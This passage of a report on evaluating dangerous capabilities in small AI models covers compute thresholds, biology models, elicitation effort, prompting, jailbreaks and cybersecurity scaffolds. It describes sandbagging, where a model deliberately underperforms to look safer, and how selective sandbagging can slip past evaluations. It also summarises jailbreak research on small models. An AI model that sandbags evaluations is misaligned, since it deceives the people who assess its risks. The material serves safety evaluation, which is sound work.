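Lowering the threshold would cover such models, along with many harmless ones. Heim and Koessler see reasons to move it in either direction. Better training methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which favours a lower threshold. A higher threshold makes more sense if testing shows that models just above the current one pose little risk, or if the current one starts to cover many small companies.

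Distillation raises a different problem, because much of what a distilled model can do comes from compute used on another model. Epoch AI identifies three uses of compute: training the teacher, running it to produce material for the student, and training the student. Rules typically count only the last. Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher, 10^23 to run it and 10^24 to train the student. The student's official total is 10^24, a hundredth of what went into training the teacher. The AI Act counts more than most rules do, since recital 111 includes the generation of synthetic data, but that would only raise the total to 1.1 × 10^24.

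Counting the teacher's training compute in full would be too broad. A tiny model distilled from the same teacher to sort emails would then have a total above 10^26 FLOP. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model only if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. That would exempt the email sorter, but as the price of compute falls, a fixed dollar limit also exempts models trained with more compute.

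Researchers also disagree about whether to count compute used after the main training run. Heim and Koessler would leave it out. They found that fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as the main run, and at most about 14 percent in the language models they knew of. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, which makes the total hard to track. The first reason is weaker now, because Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total.

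Even a complete count of FLOP would treat them all as equally useful, which they aren't. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. By those estimates, an improved model trained with between 5 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP could match an unimproved model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

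Epoch AI nevertheless thinks that compute can help regulators choose which models to examine, because new capabilities will probably keep appearing first in the models with the most compute. This seems right for new capabilities, but compute is much less useful for finding the smaller models that reach the same level within a year. To find those, an evaluator needs a filter based on what models can do.

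### How many models the thresholds catch

A filter is useful only if it leaves few enough models to test. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models (90 percent interval) will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, it forecasts 45 to 148.

Their method starts from the world's total AI compute, which they expect to grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. They get this figure by averaging two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on 3.4. They assume that 40 percent of the compute goes into training released models, falling to 30 percent from 2027. They then divide that compute among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when most of each year's compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. Finally, they draw models at random until they have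 used up the compute, and repeat this 1,000 times.

Kumar and Manning's intervals contain the actual counts for 2020 to 2023. They take confidence from this, but they fitted the method to data that includes those years, so it shows only that the method can reproduce the data it was fitted to. Their figure for the end of 2024 is a slightly better check. The method gives 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI had found 24.

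The next check is also encouraging. Epoch AI lists 33 models above the line, the newest from about mid-2025, and another 22 that might be above it. Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2025 runs from 32 to 64, so the confirmed models had reached the bottom of that range with about half a year left. This is only weak evidence about 2028, when the result will depend on how much companies are still willing to spend.

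The list also shows how hard it is for outsiders to apply a compute threshold. Epoch AI labels only 9 of the 33 estimates high-precision. For several of the others, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, it estimated compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method also partly defeats the purpose of the filter, since an outsider who uses it has already had to look at the model's capabilities.

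In a separate forecast based on the same database, Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure could range from 61 to 528, depending on investment and on how many companies compete. The database mainly includes models that are prominent, expensive or technically important, so it misses many smaller ones. Only 156 of the 324 models above 10^23 FLOP met its criteria.

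A threshold could instead rise with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning estimate that 14 to 16 new models will be within a factor of ten of the largest run each year from 2025 to 2028. This would give a regulator a stable workload and fit the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which refers to the most advanced models of the day. But a model that can help someone attack a power grid doesn't become safer when someone trains a larger one. A moving threshold would suit a regulator looking for new dangers, but a fixed one is better for dangers that arise at a particular level of ability.

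### Biology models: the hard case for any size filter

Models that work with DNA or proteins instead of ordinary text are some of the clearest exceptions to a size filter. They learn patterns from natural sequences and can propose new sequences. This is useful for designing medicines, but it might also let someone make a virus or toxin more harmful.

The 2023 US executive order on AI set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but a threshold of 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

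Two well-known biology models are well above the order's biology threshold and well below every general threshold for high-risk models. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, has 98 billion parameters and took about 10^24 FLOP to train. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, which works out to about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none.

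Laboratory results give some reason for concern. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that they had used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the viruses worked. Those viruses can't infect people, and making them took a skilled laboratory, but the experiment showed that a specialised model far smaller than the leading chatbots could help design a working virus.

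A model's hazard depends heavily on the content of its training data, which measures of model size don't capture. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of Evo 2's training data as a precaution. A developer who included them could train a more hazardous model with the same parameter count and compute.

The AI Act's wording suggests that it would not cover most specialised biology models. Designation applies only to general-purpose models, although Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output for the Commission to consider. The Commission's guidelines exclude models that do only weather forecasting or physics, even at 10^24 FLOP, and a model that handles only DNA would presumably be excluded for the same reason. Heim and Koessler say that other regulation can partly deal with dangerous low-compute models. An evaluator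 who wants to include such models should first consider what a model was trained to do and on which data, and only then its size.

### Whose effort is the test standing in for?

Once a model has passed the first filter, the evaluator has to decide how much effort is enough. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes the purpose of the test as putting an upper limit on how much harm a model could do in a particular setting. The evaluator first chooses a measure of harm, such as the number of security holes a model slips into a company's code each month. They then build a similar task that is safe to run, get the best performance they can from the model, and use the result to estimate the limit on harm in real use.

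A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do. To treat it as an upper bound, the evaluator has to argue that their effort to elicit the behaviour was at least as good as whatever would bring it out in real use. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes two versions of this argument.

In *human-bounding elicitation*, the evaluator stands in for a person who wants to misuse the model, so the right level of effort depends on who that person is. Redwood Research gives the example of a team of 100 full-time contractors testing what lone terrorists could do. If the team is larger and more skilled than the terrorists, the terrorists are unlikely to get more out of the model than the team did. The team's results would be a poor guide to what a state intelligence agency could do.

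This argument holds only while the methods available to attackers stay the same. Redwood Research points out that a developer can't find a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community, which may greatly improve the available software and fine-tuning methods after a model's release. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the tests as methods improve and tighten access if the results show greater risk. No one can tighten access to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. So a small open-weight model may need a wider safety margin than a larger model that its developer can still withdraw.

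*Generalization-bounding elicitation* addresses the risk that a model performs worse in the test than it would in use, even without a malicious user. The model might be *sandbagging*, which means deliberately underperforming to look safer than it is. It might also avoid harmful tasks despite being trained to follow every instruction, or imitate how a person would do a task when it has a better method of its own. A larger team of human experts doesn't solve these problems, because they come from how the model responds.

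One remedy for sandbagging is to fine-tune the model on tasks like those in the test, so that training penalises poor performance. This works only if the model underperforms on the training tasks too. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks and randomly picks five for training and five for the test. If the model sandbags on just one of the ten, that task has a 50 percent chance of being in the test set, where training can't correct the behaviour directly. A model that sandbags very selectively could therefore pass even with a random split.

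Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good examples, is also limited because the examples usually come from people, and the model's best strategy may not be a human one. Redwood Research notes that AI agents working on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. Training such an agent to copy the experts could make it perform worse.

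Comparing models of different sizes can help detect sandbagging. If the smaller models in a family improve steadily with size but the largest scores lower than expected, the evaluator has reason to investigate. This evidence is weak on its own, because abilities sometimes jump or fall with size for reasons unrelated to sandbagging. But an evaluator who has already run a low-effort test on the whole family can make the comparison without any further testing.

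### A cheap screen, then full effort

A two-stage process can look at models of every size without giving all of them the full treatment. In the first stage, every model takes the same short test, with a sensible prompt and basic tools. The evaluator then gives full effort to any model whose score is close enough to a level of concern:

test fully if screening score ≥ level of concern − margin

The margin is the largest improvement the evaluator expects from full effort. For example, if a score of 60 would be worrying and full effort might add up to 25 points, every model that scores at least 35 goes to the second stage.

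The ten models below and their scores on a cybersecurity test are invented. C is a distilled reasoning model, and E and H are mixture-of-experts models. In this example, the screen takes one person-day per model and full effort takes 20.

| Model | Parameters | Training FLOP | Screen | Full effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 billion | 2 × 10^23 | 9 | 17 |
| B | 8 billion | 7 × 10^23 | 21 | 40 |
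| C | 8 billion | 8 × 10^23 | 42 | 63 |
| D | 14 billion | 9 × 10^23 | 31 | 61 |
| E | 21 billion | 4 × 10^23 | 45 | 68 |
| F | 32 billion | 3 × 10^24 | 38 | 57 |
| G | 70 billion | 6 × 10^24 | 28 | 41 |
| H | 120 billion | 4 × 10^24 | 56 | 77 |
| I | 400 billion | 4 × 10^25 | 40 | 58 |
| J | 1 trillion | 2 × 10^26 | 70 | 88 |

Five of the models (C, D, E, H and J) score 60 or more with full effort. The evaluator doesn't know this in advance, and the filter determines how many of the five they find.

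| Filter | Models given full effort | Person-days | Found, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 200 | 5 |
| At least 100 billion parameters | 3 | 60 | 2 |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 2 | 40 | 1 |
| At least 8 billion parameters | 9 | 180 | 5 |
| Screen with a margin of 25 | 6 | 130 | 4 |
| Screen with a margin of 30 | 7 | 150 | 5 |

The cutoff at 100 billion parameters misses three of the five models, and the compute cutoff misses four. To catch all five, a size cutoff would have to drop to 8 billion parameters, which would exclude only one model and save just 20 days. The screen does better because it depends on what each model can do. This example deliberately includes several capable small models, so it can't show how often a size cutoff would fail in practice. If every small model had been as weak as A and B, the 100-billion cutoff would have been enough and the screen would have added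 unnecessary work.

The screen with a margin of 25 still misses D, which gains 30 points from full effort. Perhaps the screen used the wrong conversation format for D, or D refused half the questions. The evaluator would have trouble noticing the mistake because D never had the full test in the second stage. The six models that did gained between 18 and 23 points, so a margin of 25 would look safe.

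The evaluator can find this out by giving full effort to a few rejected models chosen at random. The margin of 25 rejects A, B, D and G. Testing two of them would take another 40 days and have a 50 percent chance of including D. If D were one of them, the evaluator would know to widen the margin or repair the screen. Recording why each model failed also helps, because the evaluator can then deal with refusals and formatting errors and repeat the screen before rejecting a model.

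A screen also covers only the danger it was designed for. Evo 2 would score close to zero on a cybersecurity test, even with full elicitation effort, but that score would not indicate whether it could design a virus. Biology models need their own screen, and so does any other group of models whose main hazard lies outside the standard tests.

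## Prompting: what expert and adversarial prompts reveal in small models

A model can fail a screening test because it used the wrong answer format or refused the questions. Rewriting the prompt is the easiest way to check for these problems, since it changes only the model's input. Evaluators usually start with the answer format, then add worked examples, ask for step-by-step reasoning and supply knowledge of the field. They can then try many versions of the prompt on practice questions. Getting past refusals requires separate methods, which can make the answers worse.

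### Answer format

An automated test uses a program called a parser to find the answer in a model's output. The parser typically searches for a fixed label and reads whatever follows. If the model writes the label differently, the parser finds nothing, and the test counts the answer as wrong.

Garware and Zisad (2026) report an extreme case in *When the Ruler is Broken*. They tested a system that reads security logs (records of network activity) and names the type of attack. It uses TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 450 labelled logs. The training examples used the label "THREAT_TYPE", but the model wrote "Threat Type". It scored 0 percent on 50 test logs with a strict parser that required the underscore, and 76 percent when the same outputs were read with a more tolerant parser. Claude Sonnet, a much larger model from Anthropic, scored 88 percent with the tolerant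 parser and no fine-tuning.

The model also had to rate how severe each threat was. Both parsers could read these ratings, and the model scored 58 percent with either one. This is good evidence that the parser caused the zero, not the model.

The comparison with Claude Sonnet is less certain. The two models got 38 and 44 of the 50 logs right, and the 95 percent confidence intervals, roughly 63 to 86 percent and 76 to 94 percent, overlap. Besides accepting different labels, the tolerant parser converted narrow answers, such as a particular variety of database attack, into broad categories before marking them. Garware and Zisad did not measure how often this caused a wrong answer to be marked correct. They had earlier reported 68 percent for the same system with what they describe as the same strict method, so a small change between training runs or scripts may determine whether a parser works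 at all.

Format failures probably affect small models most because they follow formatting instructions less reliably. A few hundred training examples may teach a small model the task without replacing its existing formatting habits. Small models are also more prone to repeating themselves, and Garware and Zisad saw some TinyLlama outputs loop back to the prompt. Errors compound on long tasks. A model that writes a valid command 95 percent of the time will write 20 valid commands in a row only 36 percent of the time. With a 99.5 percent success rate per command, it will do so 90 percent of the time.

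*Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) describes tests from 2023 in which Vicuna-13B, an open-weight model, struggled to interact consistently with the software running the test. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar and colleagues (2023) found that changes in formatting alone could move the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 by up to 76 points, and that larger models were still sensitive to formatting. Garware and Zisad fine-tuned only one small model, so their result can't show how much size matters.

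An easy remedy is to read some of the raw outputs before believing a low score. Garware and Zisad recommend that, for any category below 50 percent accuracy, evaluators report how many answers were wrong, how many were empty and how many the parser missed.

### Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning

Worked examples are sample questions with answers, placed in the prompt before the real question. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., OpenAI, 2020) compared models of up to 175 billion parameters and found that larger ones often gained more from such examples. Adding examples to every model's prompt can therefore widen a large model's lead over smaller ones.

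But examples show a model both how to solve the task and what an answer should look like, and a small model may badly need the second. An evaluator can separate the two effects by first giving examples that show only the format. Examples also take up space in the input. Garware and Zisad cut every input to 400 tokens, which would leave little room for worked examples alongside the log. And a model that follows examples well can also follow bad ones, as the larger models did on the hindsight neglect task.

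Asking a model to write out its reasoning used to favour large models even more strongly. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei and colleagues at Google, 2022) gave models worked examples that included the intermediate steps. On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the 540-billion-parameter PaLM's score from 18 to 57 percent, while the 8-billion-parameter version's score fell from 4.9 to 4.1 percent. The small models wrote fluent steps that didn't follow from one another, and the method began to help only at around 100 billion parameters.

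That threshold depended on how developers trained models in 2022. Developers now train small models to reason, including an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek built on Qwen3 and a 1.2-billion-parameter model that Liquid AI sells. These models write out their steps without being asked, so a prompt telling them to think step by step should add little. The setting that controls how long they reason matters more. An evaluator who leaves gpt-oss-20b on its lowest setting will underestimate it badly, however good the prompt is.

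The task also matters. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried ten ordinary prompts on five multiple-choice science tests. The table compares the prompt that asked for the answer directly with the best prompt that asked for reasoning, averaged over the Claude models they tested.

| Test | Main content | Gain from a reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|
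| WMDP Bio | knowledge relevant to biological weapons | 1 point |
| ProtocolQA | laboratory protocols | 7 points |
| VCT (text only) | practical virology | 7 points |
| CloningScenarios | planning DNA cloning | 17 points |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 25 points |

A reasoning prompt barely helps where the model mainly has to remember something, which fits Li's finding that reasoning does little for factual recall. The averages show that one default prompt can understate a model's ability by very different amounts on different tests, but not whether small or large models gained more. Anthropic also doesn't publish its models' sizes. Under the standard setup, Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, scored well below Anthropic's published results, so Zhu and colleagues retested it with its reasoning mode at maximum effort.

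### What experts add

Someone who knows the field can use the prompt to tell the model what to inspect first, which tools suit the problem and which mistakes to avoid. They can also recognise when an answer is nearly right and work out why it fell short.

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes how Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI capabilities, invited outsiders to show what AI could do in two "capture the flag" competitions. In these, contestants break into practice systems or decode files to find a hidden string of text. The first ran for 48 hours in March 2025, with 20 challenges and $7,500 in prizes to encourage AI teams. The second, a week later, had 62 challenges and more than 8,000 human teams.

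| AI agent | Work on the design | First event, out of 20 | Second event, out of 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | about 500 developer-hours | 19 | 20 |
| Imperturbable | 17 developer-hours | 19 | did not enter |
| Palisade's Claude Code | existing coding agent with a prompt for the contest | 19 | 5 |
| Palisade's React&Plan | Palisade's earlier agent | 14 | 2 |

Imperturbable's designer adapted existing agent software and then repeatedly adjusted the prompts. Most of the changes stopped the model from guessing the hidden text, made it examine the problem before choosing a strategy, or recommended tools that are easier for language models to use. None of this required a new model, and 17 hours of this work matched the result of 500 hours.

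Four of the seven agents in the first event solved 19 challenges, so the contest was too easy to separate them and doesn't show that the other 483 hours were wasted. In the harder second event, CAI solved four times as many challenges as Palisade's version of Claude Code. But that gap was mostly due to software, because about two-thirds of the challenges required the agent to contact another machine, which Palisade hadn't designed its setup to do.

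Petrov and Volkov report that Palisade's researchers had already reached 92 percent on InterCode-CTF, a set of similar hacking challenges, after five weeks of effort. Earlier work had reported at most 40 percent. Petrov and Volkov attribute both figures to GPT-4o, but the benchmark dates from 2023 and GPT-4o came out in 2024, so some of the gain may come from a newer model. Better agent software also contributed, which makes it hard to credit the prompts alone.

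In an open contest, the evaluator can't choose who enters. Palisade invited nine start-ups working on AI for hacking, and none accepted. CAI's team and three individuals volunteered. A strong result from such a contest shows that the ability exists, but a weak one may only mean that the best people didn't enter.

There is less evidence on how experts and novices compare. *CAI* (2025), written by the developers of the CAI agent, reports that people who weren't security professionals used the agent to find six valid security flaws in real systems, while professionals found four complex ones within a week. The counts can't be compared directly, because the professionals found harder flaws and the two groups weren't assigned the same targets. But the results suggest that good software can supply some of the expertise novices lack. Evaluators estimating what a novice could do should therefore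 allow for tools that experts have built.

It is still unclear whether expert help benefits small models more than large ones. An expert's plan should help a small model more, because a large model might do that planning unaided, but the small model still has to carry out the plan. The best open-weight model tested with CAI, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, solved ten challenges. Open-weight models generally solved only the easier challenges and some of medium difficulty. Petrov and Volkov didn't vary the model's size.

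### Searching over prompts

After making the obvious improvements, an evaluator can try many prompts and keep the best. The evaluator usually divides the questions into a development set and a test set, compares prompts on the development set, and runs the best one once on the test set. A program can propose new wordings and compare them automatically.

Trying several prompts is worthwhile because the best one varies. When Zhu and colleagues combined their ten ways of asking with different adversarial prompts, no single way was best for more than 20 percent of the adversarial prompts, so an evaluator who used only one would usually have missed the highest score.

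Searching for a good prompt also takes less compute on small models. By the inference rule of thumb, an evaluator can try 50 prompts on a model with 8 billion active parameters with the compute needed to try one on a model with 400 billion, if the outputs are equally long. An attacker with a small model has the same advantage. But if an evaluator tries 50 prompts on one model and one on another, the scores no longer show which model is more capable under equal effort.

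### Getting past refusals

None of these methods will help if the model understands the question and declines to answer. Evaluators then sometimes use a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get a model to answer something its developer trained it to refuse. This tests willingness as well as ability, and the two are easy to confuse:

overall score = share of questions answered × accuracy on those answered

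A model that answers 40 percent of the questions and gets 75 percent of those right scores 30 percent, the same as a model that answers every question and gets 30 percent right. The first model may be far more capable, so an evaluator needs to report both the share of questions answered and the accuracy on those questions.

A jailbreak can also lower the accuracy of the answers it obtains. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss without having to judge whether a dangerous answer was any good. They took harmless mathematics questions and multiple-choice biology questions with known answers, and made models refuse them, either by instruction or by fine-tuning. Then they applied eight kinds of jailbreak and marked the answers that came back:

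jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

The tax varied widely between jailbreaks. On school mathematics, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 normally scored 93.9 percent. The worst jailbreak cut that score by about 91 percent, to around 8 percent, while other methods barely lowered it. How often a jailbreak got the model to answer did not predict how good the answers were. The tax was mostly similarly high for Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, so Nikolić and colleagues concluded that it was not lower for more capable models.

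Results differ for more recent models. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models. Haiku 4.5, the least capable, lost an average of 33.1 percent of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7 percent. The difference is still large in percentage points (20.4 and 7.1). Many of the jailbreaks made the question harder to read, and the weaker models often failed at reading it, before they could start on the science.

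Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. Nikolić and colleagues compared sizes within one older family, while Zhu and colleagues compared newer models that differ in much besides size. The newer study also kept the best of ten prompts for each jailbreak. It measured accuracy over all questions, so any remaining refusals would count as errors, whereas the older study excluded refusals. The newer result is the better guide to current Anthropic models, but it doesn't show that having more parameters reduces the tax.

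The newer figures suggest that jailbreaks can distort comparisons between models. Suppose a small model could answer 60 percent of a test's questions correctly and a large model 80 percent, but both refuse to answer. If jailbreaks reduce the small model's accuracy by 33 percent and the large model's by 8 percent, they will score 40 and 74, widening the gap from 20 points to 34. Testing versions of the models that don't refuse would avoid this distortion, where the developer or evaluator can produce them.

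Defenders also have little reason to rely on the jailbreak tax. The strongest jailbreak in the newer study reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2 percent, and Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on a meaningful loss of capability when they argue that a model is safe. The loss may be greater on long tasks. In a preliminary experiment, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 on an agentic task by an average of 40 percent.

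Small models often answer harmful requests without an elaborate jailbreak. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 63 models with between 100 million and 7 billion parameters on 70 harmful questions. Plainly worded requests succeeded more than half the time on 24 of the models. Across eight kinds of jailbreak, the average success rate was above 40 percent for 30 of the 63 models. In *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency*, Yi, Cong and colleagues also found that most of the 13 small models they tested were susceptible to jailbreaks.

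Within this range, a model's size had little to do with how well it resisted adversarial prompts. Wang and colleagues found that training data and methods mattered more, and that Alibaba's Qwen models and Google's Gemma models resisted fairly well. A small model's resistance can also vary widely by topic, which a safety score averaged over all topics would hide. Adversarial prompts succeeded against a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 80 percent of the time when they involved illegal activity, but only 20 percent of the time when they involved hate speech.

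According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026), *Small but Dangerous* (Piano and colleagues, 2026) found that some small models that looked safe under naive testing were highly susceptible to jailbreaks tailored to them. Before calling a small model safe because it refuses, an evaluator should therefore test it with prompts made for that model as well as a standard list.

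Evaluations can also overstate risk by counting harmless answers as dangerous. Riegler and colleagues sent 225 adversarial requests each to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. An automated judge rated 40 percent of the attempts on Claude successful, but one of the researchers read those responses and found no usable harmful instructions. The judge had often counted well-organised refusals as successes. The researcher's review also lowered GPT-4o's rate from 60.9 to 45.8 percent. The exact figures are uncertain because one person did all the reading and kept no record of individual decisions. Two other automated graders scored every response, giving rates of 5 and 12 percent for Claude and 43 and 44 percent for GPT-4o. These scores support the difference between the models, but not the finding that Claude's rate was zero.

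With small models, an evaluator also has to check that the answer is useful. Wang and colleagues found that some small models, including TinyLlama models, responded to harmful requests by repeating the same sentences. Such a model doesn't refuse but can't give useful help either, so its high jailbreak score would be a poor measure of the harm it could do.

### Where prompting stops working

A prompt can't bring out a fact that the model never stored. If the evaluator supplies the fact, the score measures what the model can do with it. This may be the right test if real users would have the same information, but the evaluator should report what they supplied.

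A prompt that supplies information can also give away the answer. The prompt for Claude Sonnet in the security-log study listed the 13 allowed categories, which is a fair instruction. If it had also told the model to look for repeated failed logins, it would have done much of the analysis for it. Hints have caused the same dispute over attempts to reproduce the security flaws found by Claude Mythos, where it matters a great deal whether the evaluator had already pointed the small model to the faulty code. Evaluators can guard against this by having someone who doesn't know the answers write the prompt, giving the large model the same hints, or testing the small model again on cases where the hint is wrong.

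Trying many prompts can also overfit the prompt to the test. Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts on the same 100 questions, and each prompt would give a small model 50 percent in the long run. If chance affects each prompt's score independently, the best of the ten will score about 58 percent. A large model with a true score of 95 percent varies less by chance, and its best prompt will score about 98. The search has narrowed the measured gap from 45 points to 40 without improving either model. In practice the effect is smaller, because scores on the same questions tend to rise and fall together. Running the chosen prompt on fresh questions removes this bias.

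## Tools and scaffolds: small models and the flaws found by Claude Mythos

A model can't open a file or run a program by itself, however well an evaluator words the prompt. A scaffold gives it those abilities. In 2026, scaffolds became central to a public argument about whether cheap models could find the same security flaws as Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release widely.

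A simple scaffold for finding security flaws in a program goes through five steps.

1. It lists the program's source files and picks one, either in order or by how likely each file is to contain a flaw.
2. It puts the file into a prompt, along with instructions and perhaps some notes on common mistakes, and sends the prompt to the model.
3. It reads the reply. If the model has asked to search the code or run a command, the scaffold does this and adds the result to the next prompt.
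4. It checks any flaw that the model reports. It might ask for a second opinion from another model, or run the program on an input that the model wrote and watch for a crash.
5. If the check fails, it asks the model to try again or drops the report and moves on to the next file.

Each step can contain skill that doesn't come from the model. An expert may have written the notes on common mistakes, and an ordinary search program may have picked out the suspicious lines. A strict check can discard most of a model's wrong answers. Someone who sees only the final list of flaws may credit the model with all the skill involved.

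### One model with and without its scaffold

Researchers can separate the two contributions with an ablation, in which they remove part of a system and measure how much worse it performs. Riegler and colleagues did this with Liquid AI's 1.2-billion-parameter reasoning model. They wrote a C program of about 550 lines and planted nine flaws in it, each of a different type, along with safe code that looked suspicious.

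The full scaffold searched this program in two ways. Seven copies of the model, each with its own role, examined the source code using fixed search patterns. The scaffold also ran the program on many unusual inputs, a technique called fuzzing. The researchers wrote the starting inputs by hand, and the model produced variations on them. AddressSanitizer, a standard tool, stopped the program whenever it misused memory.

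Riegler and colleagues then removed the search patterns, the handwritten inputs and a step that corrected the model's labels for types of flaw.

| Setup | What counted as a find | Flaws found, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Full scaffold | a find by any part of the system | 9 |
| Handmade parts removed | the model cited the faulty line | 2 |
| Handmade parts removed | the model's input made the program crash | 0 |

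Without the handmade parts, the model correctly named the type of flaw for only one of the two lines it cited. The inputs it wrote to crash the program included placeholder text and unfinished commands. In the full setup, the search patterns and handwritten inputs accounted for seven of the nine finds. Only one find was credited to the model, and another part of the scaffold had also made it.

The score of nine out of nine is weak evidence of how the system would do on other programs, because the researchers revised the scaffold through five versions while testing it on these same flaws. An early version scored 100 percent by reading the answers from comments in the source code. The difference in results between the setups is more informative, because the model and the program stayed the same.

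The experiment tested only one size of model. A larger model might have found most of the flaws without the scaffold, which would then have added much less. An evaluator who measures a scaffold's contribution with one model therefore can't assume it will be the same for another.

### Eight cheap models and a FreeBSD flaw

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic limited access to a few major technology companies through Project Glasswing, which IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes as a way to reduce the risks of broad access. The companies could use the model to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar.

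This restriction makes sense only if Mythos can do things that widely available models can't. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* identifies this as the main point of dispute and reports that some security experts dismissed the announcement as marketing.

The most prominent technical reply came within two days from AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing security flaws. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, argues that the system matters more than the model. AISLE benefits commercially if customers believe this, because it builds its system with models from several developers.

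Fort tested eight cheaper models on a flaw that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. The flaw had been in the FreeBSD operating system for 17 years. One function copied data from the network into a fixed amount of memory without checking that the data would fit. An attacker could use this to take complete control of a machine running FreeBSD's file-sharing service. All eight models spotted the mistake in a single reply, without tools. They included gpt-oss-20b, which has 3.6 billion active parameters and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

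AISLE gave the models a lot of help. It showed them only the function that contained the flaw. It also told them that the function handled login data from the network, and that the length of this data came from the incoming message. The hint about length points almost directly at the missing check. Fort acknowledged that the test didn't show that open models could find and exploit the flaw on their own.

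Critics replied that AISLE had done the hardest part itself. The FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 7.5 million lines of code, and someone who doesn't know where the flaw is has to search all of it for the right function. AISLE's defenders answered that Anthropic's scaffold also narrows the search. It has Mythos rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs, then starts with the highest-rated files. But Mythos rates the files without knowing where the flaw is, while AISLE's staff chose the function because they already knew it contained the flaw.

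A second criticism concerned false alarms. Chase Brower, a reader of Fort's post, gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired version of the function, and it still reported a flaw. AISLE then tested six models on both versions, three times each. Every model found the flaw in the original code every time, but they recognised the repaired code as safe in only 6 of 18 runs. Only gpt-oss-120b judged the repaired code correctly in all three of its runs, and gpt-oss-20b never did.

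On these two pieces of code, a program that always answered "vulnerable" would have done as well as gpt-oss-20b. This comparison slightly understates the model's performance, because the model also correctly calculated how much space was left in memory. But a user who didn't already know the answer would have had trouble telling its true report from its false ones.

Fort's other tests gave mixed results. On a subtler 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system that Anthropic had featured, gpt-oss-120b was the only one of the eight models to reconstruct the whole problem. The smaller gpt-oss-20b missed it, and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B classified the code as robust. DeepSeek R1 also failed to reconstruct it, although it has about seven times as many active parameters as gpt-oss-120b. On a short piece of Java code that looked unsafe but wasn't, gpt-oss-20b was right, while gpt-oss-120b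 and many expensive models were wrong. Fort calls this result close to inverse scaling, but it rests on a single question.

### From one function to a whole kernel

A week after the announcement, AISLE published a better test. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scaffold, nano-analyzer, that goes through every file in a program. For each file, a cheap model writes a short briefing on what the code does and where outside data enters it. A second call searches the file for flaws, using a prompt with worked examples of common types. Further calls review each reported flaw over several rounds and can search the rest of the program for evidence. The scaffold never runs the program.

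AISLE used this scaffold on the same FreeBSD flaw, but gave the models the whole 1,653-line file and no hint about where to look. Three models were in both experiments.

| Model | Function only: flaw found | Function only: repair recognised | File and scaffold: flaw found | File and scaffold: repair recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
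| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

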